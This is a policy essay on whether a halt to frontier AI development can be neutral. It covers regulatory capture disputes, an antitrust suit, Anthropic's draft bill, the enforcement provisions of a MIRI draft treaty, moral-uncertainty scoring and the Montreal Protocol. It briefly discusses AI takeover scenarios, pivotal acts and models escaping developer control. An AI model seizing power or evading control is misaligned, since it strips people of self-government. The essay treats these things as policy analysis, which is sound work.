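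American air pollution law has long held new power plants to stricter standards than old ones, a practice known as grandfathering. Robert Stavins reviewed such rules in *Vintage-Differentiated Environmental Regulation* (2006) and concluded that they slow the replacement of old equipment and can lead to more pollution than having no rule. He also noted that the owners of existing plants can lobby, while the owners of future plants often don't exist yet. An AI halt would face the same pressure. But a company with an old power plant could usually still build a new one if it paid for better filters, whereas under MIRI's cap no payment would let a newcomer train a larger model.

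### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when an industry gets the government to regulate for the industry's benefit instead of the public's. In October 2025, David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's chief adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and said that its lobbying threatened start-ups, as the partisan Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) recounts. Earlier in 2025, Sacks had agreed that people could legitimately worry about uncontrollable superintelligence and lost jobs. He complained that Anthropic exaggerated those worries far beyond the evidence.

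Amodei answered that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers, so the company had no reason to harm them. He also pointed to California's SB 53, which exempts smaller companies from its heaviest requirements. Anthropic (2025) had endorsed the bill that September.

The exemption is a good answer to the charge about start-ups, but it doesn't rule out an advantage over other large companies. SB 53 mostly requires developers to do things that Anthropic already did, such as publishing a safety policy, so the law cost Anthropic little, while a large competitor without such a policy had to write one. This is close to Salop and Scheffman's point that a mandatory standard can be almost free for the firm that wants it. But a safety law is supposed to raise the costs of careless companies. A sincere safety advocate and a cynical lobbyist could both support the same clause, so readers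 can't infer the motive behind it from its text.

Sacks's later objections concern licensing more than halts. In August 2026 he attacked a proposal for a new body to test and approve models before release, which he attributed to Amodei and Hassabis. He called it a "DMV for AI", after the state offices where Americans queue for driving licences, and predicted that it would slow American companies so much that China would win. Long waits for approval would also hurt Anthropic, which releases models often. It would gain commercially only if the delays hurt its competitors more, or if customers trusted approved models enough to pay extra for them.

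In September, Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called for a slowdown, and Sacks told them to go ahead with one. According to Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026), he wrote that the two companies had a duopoly at the frontier, and that "the easiest way not to build superintelligence" was for them to agree not to build it. He argued that they needed neither an antitrust exemption nor a system of official approval. In his view they already had commercial reasons for caution, since customers want reliable models and a damaging cyberattack could expose the companies to enormous lawsuits.

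Sacks was right that a leader can slow down somewhat by itself. On 30 November, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment. The company presumably gave something up by delaying, which is modest evidence that it doesn't only want to restrain others. But MIRI has in mind a halt lasting decades. A leader that stopped for years would lose its lead to the next company, and if MIRI is right about the danger, humanity would be no safer.

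*Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) describes Sacks's alternative as product liability, which makes companies pay for the harm their products cause. Liability is easier on newcomers than licensing is, because a company that harms nobody pays little. But it works poorly for the largest harms, because a start-up with $10 million can't lose more than that, however much damage its model does, and no court would be left to award damages after human extinction.

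Pointing to people's interests can't settle this argument, because nearly everyone in it has some. Sacks has made his career investing in technology companies, many of which would prefer lighter rules. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss set a more demanding standard in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014). An accuser must show that a policy moved away from the public interest and towards the industry's, and that the industry meant to cause this and plausibly did. For AI, the first part requires a view of the public interest. Someone who thinks the risk of extinction is tiny will see a strict licensing law as a favour to large companies, while someone who puts the risk at 10% may think the public needs that law even if large companies profit from it.

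### The antitrust suit

If leading companies voluntarily slowed down together, they might be breaking the law. On 12 September 2026 Amodei published the essay calling for an industry-wide slowdown, and Altman, Musk and Hassabis publicly agreed that day. The following Friday, four paying chatbot users sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's company SpaceXAI in federal court in California, according to the Associated Press story *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Los Angeles Times, 2026). They want to represent subscribers nationwide, and they allege that the companies agreed to slow down, which would make subscriptions less valuable.

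The plaintiffs object that the four companies chose to "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability", as Hindustan Times' *'Violates antitrust laws'* reports. They don't object to a company slowing down by itself for safety. They also cite a July statement in which senior employees of several labs acknowledged intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) adds that the plaintiffs accept the companies' right to ask Congress or the White House for regulation.

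American law makes roughly the same distinctions. To win, the plaintiffs would have to prove an agreement, and four executives publicly supporting the same idea may not amount to one. If there was an agreement, safety might be a weak defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court refused to accept that competition itself was the problem. Companies can, however, jointly lobby for a law that restricts competition, under a doctrine named partly after Pennington, the coal case that Salop and Scheffman used as an example.

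Amodei's essay had already asked the US government to help arrange safety discussions between labs, or at least to issue a narrow antitrust waiver for them. Altman replied that OpenAI welcomed a federal framework but did not think the companies needed to wait for legislation or an exemption before starting.

An agreement among only these four companies would do less to entrench them than a legal halt would. Meta, DeepSeek and every start-up could carry on, so the four would give up part of their lead. Subscribers would probably lose out, because they would get slower improvements for the same monthly fee while the companies saved money on training. To keep their lead, the four would need a law that also bound everyone behind them. A legislature could debate such a law in public and add protections for small firms, whereas executives who settled the matter privately would answer only to their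 shareholders. The legal route is therefore better for neutrality in procedure, though it can do more damage to neutrality in effect.

### Anthropic's leaked bill

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. The bill would determine who could stop an individual model and on what grounds, but would not halt AI development. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* summarizes the terms. The government could block a model only if officials could foresee an imminent disaster, defined as over $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people dead or badly hurt. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Only the Commerce Department could seek to suspend a model, and it would need an order from a federal judge. AI companies could pay their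 outside evaluators, as long as the payment didn't depend on the result.

Small companies would be largely unaffected if the bill followed Anthropic's published framework. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the framework covers only developers that train very large models and have either annual AI revenue above $500 million or an annual AI research budget above $1 billion. But Sacks objected that the draft's lower threshold for frontier systems could affect much of Silicon Valley and hurt start-ups, according to a Russian news report, *Anthropic перепишет часть законопроекта об ИИ после критики со стороны специалистов* (2026).

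Safety advocates made almost the opposite complaint. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, argued that Anthropic had put its business interests ahead of safety. The draft was weaker on enforcement than the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill already before the House, and would override important state laws. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act in some key ways. He suggested that someone who takes safety seriously might still want to limit emergency powers that a president could use against a company he disliked.

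Anthropic had reason to worry about that. The Trump administration had banned it from the Pentagon in February, and in June forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks. A high bar for blocking models would protect the company from similar treatment, but would also protect it if one of its models really were dangerous.

Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* quotes a reply from Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team. Cimino said the thresholds for harm came directly from California law and it was probably time to reconsider them. He said Anthropic would revise the section on state laws and was working on ways to stop companies from shopping around for lenient evaluators. He also defended the role of the courts, arguing that the power to halt a model needs safeguards against abuse. Mowshowitz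 answered that when a mistake could be irreversible, officials should stop the model first and argue afterwards.

The safety advocates' accusation fits the draft better than the other one does. Anthropic would gain mostly from the draft's limits on the government's power over large developers, and those limits would protect OpenAI and Google just as much. Start-ups below the framework's thresholds would bear few direct costs, although a fast-growing one would face a sudden increase on reaching them. None of this shows why Anthropic wrote the draft as it did. Cimino described it as a starting point for discussion, and a company that sincerely wanted stronger rules might still have offered a Republican Congress something it could pass.

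## If no halt is neutral, does the case for a minimal halt fail?

Every choice in drafting a halt, from the definition of danger to the treatment of old models, favours somebody. An opponent can turn this into an argument against halting at all:

1. A government may impose a halt on people who object to it only if the halt is neutral.
2. Every halt takes sides on contested values and shifts advantage between parties, so no halt is neutral.
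3. Imposing a halt that isn't neutral means forcing one group's values on everyone else.
4. Supporters of a minimal halt condemn a takeover for exactly that reason.

The argument against even a minimal halt has three premises: every halt takes sides, a government must be neutral to be legitimate, and any departure from neutrality is a kind of takeover. If all three are true, no government may impose a halt, and supporters who try are doing on a smaller scale what they fear others will do with ASI. The first premise has the most support, and the other two are much weaker.

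### What neutrality asks of a law

Political philosophers have argued since the 1970s over whether a state should be neutral between its citizens' ideas of what makes a life worth living. Most of them, like Rawls, don't ask for neutrality in effect, because virtually no policy would meet that standard, as Patten explains in *Liberal Neutrality*. For example, a fair distribution of wealth is hard on people with expensive tastes, but liberals don't think the state owes them compensation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy*, defenders of neutrality usually mention neutrality in effect only to set it aside, though Steven Wall has argued that they do so too quickly.

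Neutrality in aim is easier to achieve, and Rawls hoped that his theory of justice would achieve it. Rudisill, in *The Neutrality of the State and Its Justification In Rawls and Mill*, reads Rawls as claiming neutrality in procedure too, because the theory starts from ideas that citizens of different faiths and philosophies are supposed to share. Rawls was more guarded, and conceded that his principles express much more than procedural values. Not everyone shares those starting ideas, either. Rudisill takes from John Stuart Mill the example of a strict Calvinist who thinks that all human good lies in obedience. That Calvinist has no reason to accept a theory that begins by accommodating everybody's different plans of life.

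A halt can appeal to a more widely shared value, since almost everyone wants humanity to survive, but some people dissent even from this. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued in a 2023 talk that AI will succeed humans as the leading form of intelligence, and that people should prepare for this instead of resisting it. A permanent ban on ASI isn't neutral towards that view.

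Patten thinks neutrality in aim isn't enough. Suppose legislators give one church special privileges because they expect this to make citizens more law-abiding. They needn't believe the church's teachings, so their aim is neutral between religions, but the law plainly favours one of them. Similarly, a government might cap training to prevent extinction, then exempt one company because a single company is easy to watch. That company's competitors would have good reason to complain, even if the government's only aim was to prevent extinction.

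Patten therefore proposes a further test, neutrality of treatment, which a policy meets if the policy itself accommodates rival views equally. In one of his examples, a town opens a field to anyone who wants to play a team sport. Softball players benefit a great deal, while the few cricket players still can't find enough people for a game. The effects are unequal, but the town has treated both groups alike. If it taxed one group's equipment at 15% and the other's at 25%, it would treat them unequally, even if nobody changed sports as a result.

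The test was designed for ways of life, but it works fairly well for companies and states. A cap on new training runs is like the open field because it sets the same limit for everyone, even though some developers need large models more than others. The American and Chinese vetoes in the MIRI draft are more like the unequal tax. A critic can use this test to object to particular clauses and ask what justifies them, which is more useful than objecting that no halt is neutral.

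Even then, unequal treatment wouldn't be enough to defeat the case for a minimal halt. Patten regards neutrality as a weighty reason that other reasons can outweigh. He values it because it gives people a fair opportunity to live by their own convictions, so he asks how badly a law damages that opportunity, how important the law's purpose is, and whether the state could achieve that purpose more neutrally. Although Patten defends neutrality, his view contradicts the opponent's first premise. Perfectionist philosophers such as Joseph Raz reject the premise more completely, because they think a state may promote good ways of life even when citizens disagree about them.

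Patten also thinks the state doesn't owe neutrality to views that would deny other people the same opportunity. Someone who wanted to replace humanity with AI regardless of what everyone else preferred couldn't complain that a halt was unfair to that ambition. But a government would owe a serious answer to a cancer patient who objected to a halt because they wanted better AI to help find a cure.

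Some of the judgements behind a halt, such as how much risk to accept, may lie outside the debate on neutrality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy* describes three common versions of the principle of state neutrality. In the first, the state may promote the good only if its subjects consent. In the second, it may do so only if society broadly agrees. In the third, it must not justify its actions by conceptions of the good that reasonable people dispute. All three concern conceptions of the good, but two people can have the same idea of a good life and still disagree about whether to accept a 2% risk of losing it. Governments settle such disagreements whenever they set a speed limit, and few people think this makes speed limits illegitimate.

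A subtler complaint is that a halt favours people who like to keep their options open. Somebody who is sure what the future should contain, whether from religious faith or faith in technology, gains little from decades of further discussion. Liberalism has faced the similar criticism that a neutral state is biased towards individualists, which Kymlicka (1989) argued in *Liberal individualism and liberal neutrality* rests on misreadings of liberal theory. Supporters of a halt can reply that the believer can still live by her faith and try to convert others, and loses only the chance to have a machine settle the question for everybody. To her that is a real loss, but it is hard to see how any arrangement could give every believer that chance at once.

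### Whether a less drastic measure would do

The harder part of Patten's test for a halt is whether a government could prevent the catastrophe with a gentler policy. Scher and colleagues say a halt is the only acceptable protection against misaligned ASI and argue against two of the main alternatives.

One alternative to a halt is to build defences, as societies do against most dangerous technologies. Scher and colleagues reply that attack is sometimes much cheaper than defence, as it may be with biological weapons. Even where defenders would eventually win, attackers might get there first. For example, AI could become able to break into power stations before anyone had used it to secure them. They think it overwhelmingly likely that ASI would make possible at least one catastrophic technology that nobody could defend against in time. An opponent could accept the argument about pathogens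 and conclude only that governments should control DNA synthesis more tightly, so the reply also depends on the claim that ASI would produce dangers nobody can list in advance.

The other alternative is a short pause in which fairly capable AI does most of the alignment research. Scher and colleagues admit that this might work, but call relying on it an irresponsible gamble. The AI doing the research would have to be aligned already, or its developers would need a way to get honest work out of it anyway. Weaker systems might be unable to solve the problem, and stronger ones would be more dangerous. A person who gives the plan an 80% chance of success will disagree with one who gives it 20% about whether a decades-long halt is necessary, even if they care equally about neutrality.

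### Doing nothing also takes sides

A legislator who finds every halt partisan may not achieve neutrality by staying out of the matter. *The Impossibility of Political Neutrality* (Iwasa, 2010) recounts one of Raz's reasons for doubting that inaction is neutral, which comes from an example by Alan Montefiore. Two children ask their father to take their side in a quarrel. If he refuses to get involved, the older and stronger child will win, and the same will happen if he helps both equally. He may be neutral in a sense, but the weaker child won't find this fair.

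Raz's other example is Uruguay during a war between Ethiopia and Somalia. Uruguay had no dealings with either country, but suppose it could have supplied something that only one of them lacked. If withholding the goods counts as hindering that country, Uruguay would have to start supplying them to be neutral. Yet most people would say that starting to supply them would break its neutrality. Whether Uruguay is neutral depends on the baseline used to measure help and harm, and Raz thought there was no rational ground for preferring one baseline to the others.

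Wojciech Sadurski replied that the baseline is what the warring countries could reasonably expect. Neither expected anything from Uruguay, so it hindered nobody by staying out. Iwasa answers that people with different assumptions can reasonably expect different things. For example, investors who bought shares in AI companies expected the law to let those companies train ever larger models. A family living near a data centre may have expected the law to stop any company from doing something that its own chief executive thinks could end in catastrophe. A halt takes something away if the baseline is what the investors expected, but it restores a protection if the baseline is what the family expected.

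Iwasa goes further and argues that political neutrality is almost impossible even in simple cases. If one citizen wants −4 units of something and another wants 6, a state can be neutral by providing 1, which is equally far from both. But if a third citizen wants 1, no amount is equally far from all three. The state can then get closer to neutrality only by providing an absurd amount, such as 1,000, that displeases everyone about equally.

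The arithmetic is right, but it makes neutrality seem undesirable. By that standard, a treaty banning every computer would be more neutral than a cap at 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. If three countries preferred caps of 10<sup>23</sup>, 10<sup>24</sup> and 10<sup>26</sup>, they could still choose one by a vote that all of them regarded as fair, and the vote would be legitimate even though one country got its preferred cap. A procedure can therefore be neutral even when equal satisfaction is impossible. If neutrality has several dimensions, as Tahzib (2019) argues, saying only that a halt "isn't neutral" leaves out most of what matters.

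### Halt, no halt and takeover

If doing nothing takes sides too, supporters of a halt have to show that it wrongs people less than the alternatives would.

| | No halt | Negotiated halt | Takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | A few companies, and the governments that let them continue | The governments that sign | One group |
| What everyone else must bear | A risk of extinction or of a takeover | Slower progress, monitoring and perhaps force | Permanent rule by that group |
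| Who could reverse it | Governments, until a catastrophe or takeover happens | The governments that control the halt | Probably nobody outside the group |

Defenders of a minimal halt often begin by arguing that a company trying to build ASI exposes people in every country to a risk that hardly any of them have agreed to. This is a strong complaint, but consent can't be an absolute rule. Robert Nozick discussed the difficulty in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974): if nobody could impose any risk on others without permission, almost everything people do would be illegal, including driving. Consent also counts against a halt, because a farmer in Kenya who never agreed to let OpenAI risk her life hasn't agreed to let Washington and Beijing decide which computers her country may own either.

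She would lose everything if ASI killed her, but under the halt she would lose only some part of what better AI might have brought. Opponents can fairly add that a halt actively stops people who are trying to help the sick, much as a government would if it banned a promising drug. This gives a patient with a fatal disease a stronger complaint than the farmer's, and an argument from consent has to count both.

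The second defence is that people can undo a halt but not extinction, and probably not a takeover. The usual reply is that a long halt can also entrench the present order. Inspectors would build careers on the halt, owners of existing data centres would profit from it, and governments with vetoes would have little reason to give them up. The five states with vetoes in the United Nations Security Council have kept them since 1945, because amending the Charter requires all five to agree.

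If a halt had a 5% chance each decade of becoming irreversible, the chance over fifty years would be about 23%. That is no smaller than many estimates of the risk from AI, so "we can always lift it later" is not an adequate defense of a halt. But a permanent halt would be less bad than a takeover. People living under a frozen AI treaty could still change their governments, beliefs and laws on everything else, just as Britain and France lost their empires while keeping their seats on the Security Council, and most of today's countries became independent in the same period. Under a takeover, the rulers would decide how much of that change to permit.

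A third defence is that people can support the same halt for different reasons. In 1995, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein described "incompletely theorized agreements", in which people who disagree about first principles agree on a particular result. Judges and legislators often rely on them.

Rawls would have asked how long such an agreement could last. He distinguished an overlapping consensus, in which people support common rules for their own moral reasons, from a modus vivendi, a truce that each side keeps only while it has nothing to gain by breaking it. A treaty between the United States and China would probably begin as a truce. Scher and colleagues call a race to superintelligence "lose-lose", and if both governments believed this, neither would expect to gain by cheating. If one of them came to think it could control ASI, the treaty would depend on inspections and on what the other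 government could do about a violation.

### Surveillance and force

Enforcement is the best evidence for the charge that a halt resembles a takeover. Article XII of the MIRI draft lets any one member take "Protective Actions" if it has credible evidence that someone is violating the agreement by working towards ASI, or is about to. These actions include sabotaging computers, seizing chips and bombing data centres, and they can target a country that never signed.

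Scher and colleagues require the action to be necessary, proportionate and a last resort. Except in emergencies, sanctions or an appeal to the Security Council should come first. The attacker must publish its reasons, name its targets and state the conditions on which it will stop. It may not annex territory or use the action as a pretext for overthrowing a government. It must keep harm to civilians as small as practical, though "subject to mission requirements". Other members promise not to retaliate against a strike that meets the conditions or treat it as aggression.

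The Executive Council would review each action only after it was taken. Since the council decides by consensus, the United States or China could apparently block a finding against itself, while a smaller member that attacked without good evidence could not. Members could also raise a dispute about a misused strike, but the data centre would already have been destroyed. The accused government would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself.

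Scher and colleagues defend writing all this down on the grounds that governments already use force against weapons programmes they fear, and a treaty that acknowledges this can also set limits. They cite Stuxnet, the malicious software that wrecked many of Iran's uranium centrifuges around 2010 and was reportedly the work of the United States and Israel. They also cite the Israeli and American air strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. These cases show that states carry out such attacks, but not that other states accept them. When Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, the Security Council, including the United States, voted unanimously to condemn the attack.

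A treaty also can't bind a country that stays outside it. Suppose a nuclear-armed state refused to join and a member bombed one of its data centres. That state would never have promised not to retaliate, and might treat the strike as the start of a war. Someone who puts the chance of extinction from ASI at 50% could still think it worth threatening such strikes, but for someone who puts it at 0.1%, Article XII might well add more danger than the rest of the treaty removes.

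Monitoring raises a similar problem in peacetime. Officials could interview researchers and track where people with relevant skills work. When the council called a challenge inspection, the host country would have to give access within 24 hours, and foreign officials could search people and vehicles leaving the site. The technical body would pass everything it learned, unfiltered, to the United States and China. A security service could use the same information to recruit a rival's best engineers or to intimidate a critic who studies machine learning.

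The United Nations inspections in Iraq, one of the precedents Scher and colleagues cite for protective action, support this worry. In 1999 American officials admitted that US spies had worked undercover on the inspection teams. The inspectors' task was legitimate and they destroyed many weapons, but the access it required was also useful to a government with its own aims.

Scher and colleagues think an open race carries a greater danger of authoritarian rule than a halt does. To limit abuse of a halt, they suggest keeping each authority narrow, putting several countries in control and making the system transparent. They also point out that the US government already conducts extensive surveillance, restricts the publication of nuclear research and inspects nuclear plants. A civil libertarian will find the surveillance more worrying than reassuring.

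On this evidence, a halt can give some states dangerous power over others. That power would still be narrower than in a takeover, and rival states would share it. American and Chinese inspectors could stop a laboratory in São Paulo from training a model, but they would have no authority over Brazil's taxes, schools or elections, and the American and Chinese governments would watch each other for abuses. If the two began to act together against everyone else, a halt would lose much of what distinguishes it from a takeover.

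### A treaty and a unilateral act

A treaty and a pivotal act might stop exactly the same training runs, but they differ in how people come to be bound by the decision. A laboratory whose AI could disable every rival would have no mandate to use it that way, and nobody could make it give up the AI afterwards. Defenders of unilateral action sometimes compare it to putting out a fire before consulting the neighbours. Nobody wants a vote while a house is burning, but firefighters act under powers the town gave them beforehand, and they leave when the fire is out. The laboratory might intend to do nothing further, but everyone else would have to trust its word on that and its judgement that there had been an emergency.

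Governments negotiating a halt can see the rules before accepting them, demand changes and refuse to sign. Their citizens can object, at least in countries that allow it. This gives people who would lose from a halt some say in its terms, though its effects still wouldn't be neutral.

Consent to a treaty comes in degrees, though. A government's signature doesn't guarantee that its people agree, particularly where they can't vote it out. International law voids a treaty signed under threat of force, but not one signed under economic pressure. Scher and colleagues would use sanctions to bring in reluctant states. A small country that joined to keep its supply of chips would have legally consented, but its government might feel it had little choice.

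The MIRI draft also allows unilateral action. Its members would agree in advance that any one of them may use force, but a single government would decide when the evidence was good enough. That prior agreement makes the arrangement closer to the fire brigade than to the laboratory for members, but a strike on a country outside the agreement would be as unilateral as the acts Yudkowsky imagined.

### Choosing when unsure about values

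Comparing these options requires some view of how much survival, present welfare and self-government matter, and a thoughtful person may be unsure. An invented example shows one way to decide. A legislator accepts a single set of forecasts about AI but can't choose between three moral views:

- The survival view gives overwhelming weight to preventing human extinction. She gives it a credence of 0.5, meaning that she thinks it has an even chance of being right.
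- The present-people view counts only the welfare of people now alive, many of whom would gain from better AI soon. Her credence in it is 0.3.
- The self-government view objects above all to some people ruling others without their agreement. Her credence in it is 0.2.

She has four options: no halt, a narrow halt on the largest general-purpose training runs, a broad halt that also covers many ordinary models and much research, and a takeover by a careful group. Each option has a score under each view. To evaluate an option, she multiplies each of its scores by her credence in the corresponding view and adds the results. For the narrow halt, this gives 0.5 × 80 + 0.3 × 30 + 0.2 × 20 = 53.

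| Option | Survival (0.5) | Present people (0.3) | Self-government (0.2) | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No halt | 0 | 60 | 50 | 28 |
| Narrow halt | 80 | 30 | 20 | 53 |
| Broad halt | 82 | 5 | −40 | 34.5 |
| Takeover | 90 | 10 | −100 | 28 |

The narrow halt wins easily because it achieves most of what people who hold the survival view want and is tolerable to everyone else. No group ranks it first, since people who hold the survival view prefer a takeover and people who hold the other two views prefer no halt. The narrow halt is not neutral, because it leaves people who hold either of those other two views worse off by their own standards.

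Widening the definition of danger cuts the halt's lead over no halt from 25 points to 6.5. The broad halt scores two points higher than the minimal halt on the survival view, but 25 points lower on the present-people view and 60 lower on self-government. Drafters who add one more banned technique or category of model "to be safe" may therefore lose most of the case for halting.

The result also depends on her credences. If she varies her credence in the survival view and keeps the ratio of the other two fixed, the narrow halt beats no halt when that credence is above about 27%, and the broad halt beats no halt above about 46%. Above about 86%, the takeover ranks first. A person who is nearly certain that only survival matters will find a takeover attractive, so other people have good reason to worry if anyone who runs an AI laboratory is that certain.

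Many philosophers doubt that anyone can add these scores. The sum assumes that a point on the survival view is worth the same as a point on the self-government view, but neither view includes a way to convert one into the other. If the legislator multiplied all the self-government scores by ten, that view's ranking of the options would stay the same, but the option of no halt would now win by 118 to 89. Any multiplier above about five changes the winner.

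She could rescale each view so that its worst option scores 0 and its best scores 100. The narrow halt then comes out best with about 74, followed by the broad halt at 54, the takeover at 53 and no halt at 50. But these scores depend on which options she lists. The takeover is so bad on the self-government view that it raises the narrow halt's rescaled score to 80. If she removed the takeover from her list, the same halt would score only 67 on that view. In *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord prefer to equalize how widely each view's scores vary, measured by their variance. Some views cannot be scored at all, such as the view that a takeover is simply forbidden, which no finite number can express.

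Bostrom proposed a different approach in 2009, which he had been developing with Ord. The legislator imagines a moral parliament where each view has delegates in proportion to her credence in it. Of a hundred seats, survival gets 50, present people 30 and self-government 20. The delegates bargain and then vote. They act as if an option's share of the votes were its chance of being chosen, so even delegates with a bare majority have a reason to make deals.

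Without a deal, the 50 survival delegates would vote for a takeover and the other 50 for no halt. By each view's own scores, the expected value of this lottery is 45 for survival, 35 for present people and −25 for self-government. A guaranteed narrow halt would score 80, 30 and 20. The survival and self-government delegates would both gain a lot, so they have good reason to agree to it. The present-people delegates would lose five points and would ask for something in return, perhaps permission to train larger medical models. If that were worth more than five points to them and lowered the others' scores only slightly, all three groups would be better off than without a deal. This doesn't require comparing points across views, because each delegate uses only his or her own scale.

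One difficulty with the method is that the deal rests partly on a threat. The self-government delegates accept a halt they dislike largely because the survival delegates might otherwise get a takeover. If a takeover were not on the agenda, the survival delegates would vote for the broad halt instead, and the lottery would be worth 5 to the self-government view rather than −25. Its delegates would still gain from a narrow halt, but they could hold out for better terms. Whoever sets the agenda therefore affects the bargain, as in a real parliament.

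The delegates also represent only the legislator's own doubts, so they can help her decide how to vote but can't consent on behalf of the people who would have to live under the halt.

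## How could a halt be drafted more fairly?

Drafters can publish their reasons, put time limits on privileges and let people appeal, even though they can't get everyone's consent to a halt. Regulators and diplomats have tried most of these remedies on other hazards. Nearly all of them reduce safety or speed, so a drafter who expects ASI in two years will want fewer of them than one who expects it in thirty.

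### Who estimates the risk and who accepts it

Some regulators state how much danger they will tolerate. In the United States, a failure that would stop an airliner from flying on and landing safely should happen at most once in a billion flight-hours. British nuclear regulators call a yearly risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) collects such figures and proposes similar limits for the most advanced AI. Companies and outside assessors would estimate the risk, and regulators would ideally decide how much to accept. Companies have worse incentives for that decision because outsiders would suffer much of the harm.

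The existing limits vary widely. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, Swiss rules for fixed installations and tunnels do not allow a yearly chance of one in a billion. British rules for transporting dangerous substances allow one in a million, a thousand times more, although engineers in both countries use the same physics.

Nobody designed these scales for extinction. A Dutch nuclear rule caps the yearly probability of an accident with 10 × *N* deaths at 10<sup>−5</sup>/*N*<sup>2</sup>, so the limit becomes much stricter as accidents get larger. For eight billion deaths, it would be about 1.6 × 10<sup>−23</sup>, which no forecaster could distinguish from zero. Drafters who borrowed the formula would ban almost any AI research that carried a conceivable risk of extinction.

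Koessler and colleagues accept that estimates of AI risk are still unreliable, so they would use risk limits to inform decisions but not to settle them. They also worry that a fixed limit gives people an incentive to produce low estimates. One safeguard is to divide the estimate among separate assessors. For a biological attack, one could estimate how much an AI helps with planning it, another with acquiring the germ, and a third with releasing it. Any one of them would then find it harder to manipulate the total.

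Companies have been slow to adopt the idea. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reports that companies still mostly set limits on what a model can do, rather than on the likelihood and severity of harm. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored one developer 4% on setting a risk tolerance, partly because it promised to keep risk "acceptable" without defining the word.

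The draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) could also require its technical body to publish a risk estimate with each threshold it proposes, and its Executive Council to publish the risk it is accepting and the benefits it is giving up. MIRI has published the reasoning behind its own thresholds, but not the probability that they are too high or the value of the benefits forgone. Governments publish such values in other fields. The US Department of Transportation, for example, has in recent years valued preventing one death at about $13 million, and people who think that is too low can challenge it.

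Publishing the weight given to each value could also wreck an agreement. Washington and Beijing might both accept a cap of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, but each for reasons the other would find offensive. They could avoid some of this trouble by publishing separate statements of their reasons instead of negotiating a joint one.

### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is the best precedent for negotiating exemptions in the open. It phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, including the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. At first the treaty required industrial countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. Its members tightened the limits as the evidence grew, and in 1992 they agreed to end production in those countries by 1996, except for essential uses.

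A use counts as essential only if it is necessary for health or safety or critical to the functioning of society, and if no acceptable substitute is technically and economically feasible. The applicant must also have taken every affordable step to reduce emissions, and recycled stocks must be too small to meet the need. A government nominates a use and an amount. The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel, whose experts come from industry, universities and governments, reviews the request, but the member states decide. They usually gave permission for only a year or two at a time.

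Asthma inhalers were the main case. Patients couldn't go without them while companies tested new propellants, so governments asked for CFCs year after year, in shrinking amounts, until the mid-2010s.

Members were more lenient with methyl bromide, a gas that farmers used to kill pests in soil. Growers could qualify for an exemption if losing the gas would cause "a significant market disruption", a test that protects profits as well as health. In 2005, the first year of the ban in industrial countries, the United States obtained exemptions for an amount equal to more than a third of its 1991 consumption, largely for crops such as strawberries and tomatoes. Ending these exemptions took more than a decade of repeated bargaining.

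Developing countries that used little of the chemicals got ten extra years to comply. China and India stayed out at first because they didn't want to pay to fix a problem that rich countries had mostly caused. In 1990 the members agreed to create the Multilateral Fund, which pays developing countries' extra costs of switching to other chemicals, and both countries joined soon afterwards. The fund is run by seven developing and seven industrial countries and has since provided more than $4 billion.

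The treaty also keeps either group from outvoting the other. If members can't reach consensus on deeper cuts, a two-thirds vote can impose them, but only if it includes a majority of both the developing countries and the rest. The treaty was also coercive, since members restricted trade in the chemicals with countries that stayed out. Every member of the United Nations has now joined.

Scher and colleagues mention the protocol only as an example of Congress passing a law to carry out a treaty. The protocol's procedures would fill several gaps in their draft, which has no test of need for exemptions, no deadline for them and no fund for countries that give something up.

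### Where the comparison fails

Substitutes for CFCs existed or were close to being developed. DuPont, the largest producer, announced in 1988 that it would stop making CFCs, and it expected to sell the replacements. Nobody has a substitute for a general AI far more capable than today's. Narrow models may be enough for some purposes, but a patient who hopes that superintelligence will cure a disease has no comparable substitute to wait for. Applicants could also claim much more easily that nothing else would work, because nobody could test the claim without training the model.

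The harm from CFCs also rose roughly with the amount released, so a small exemption did little damage. If MIRI is right about ASI, a single mistaken exemption could kill everyone. Cheating on CFCs was less dangerous for the same reason, and it was easier to catch because other countries could measure the gases in the air. An illegal training run leaves no such trace. In 2018, scientists monitoring the atmosphere reported large new emissions of CFC-11, and later work traced much of it to eastern China. The emissions then fell sharply.

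### Old models and shared gains

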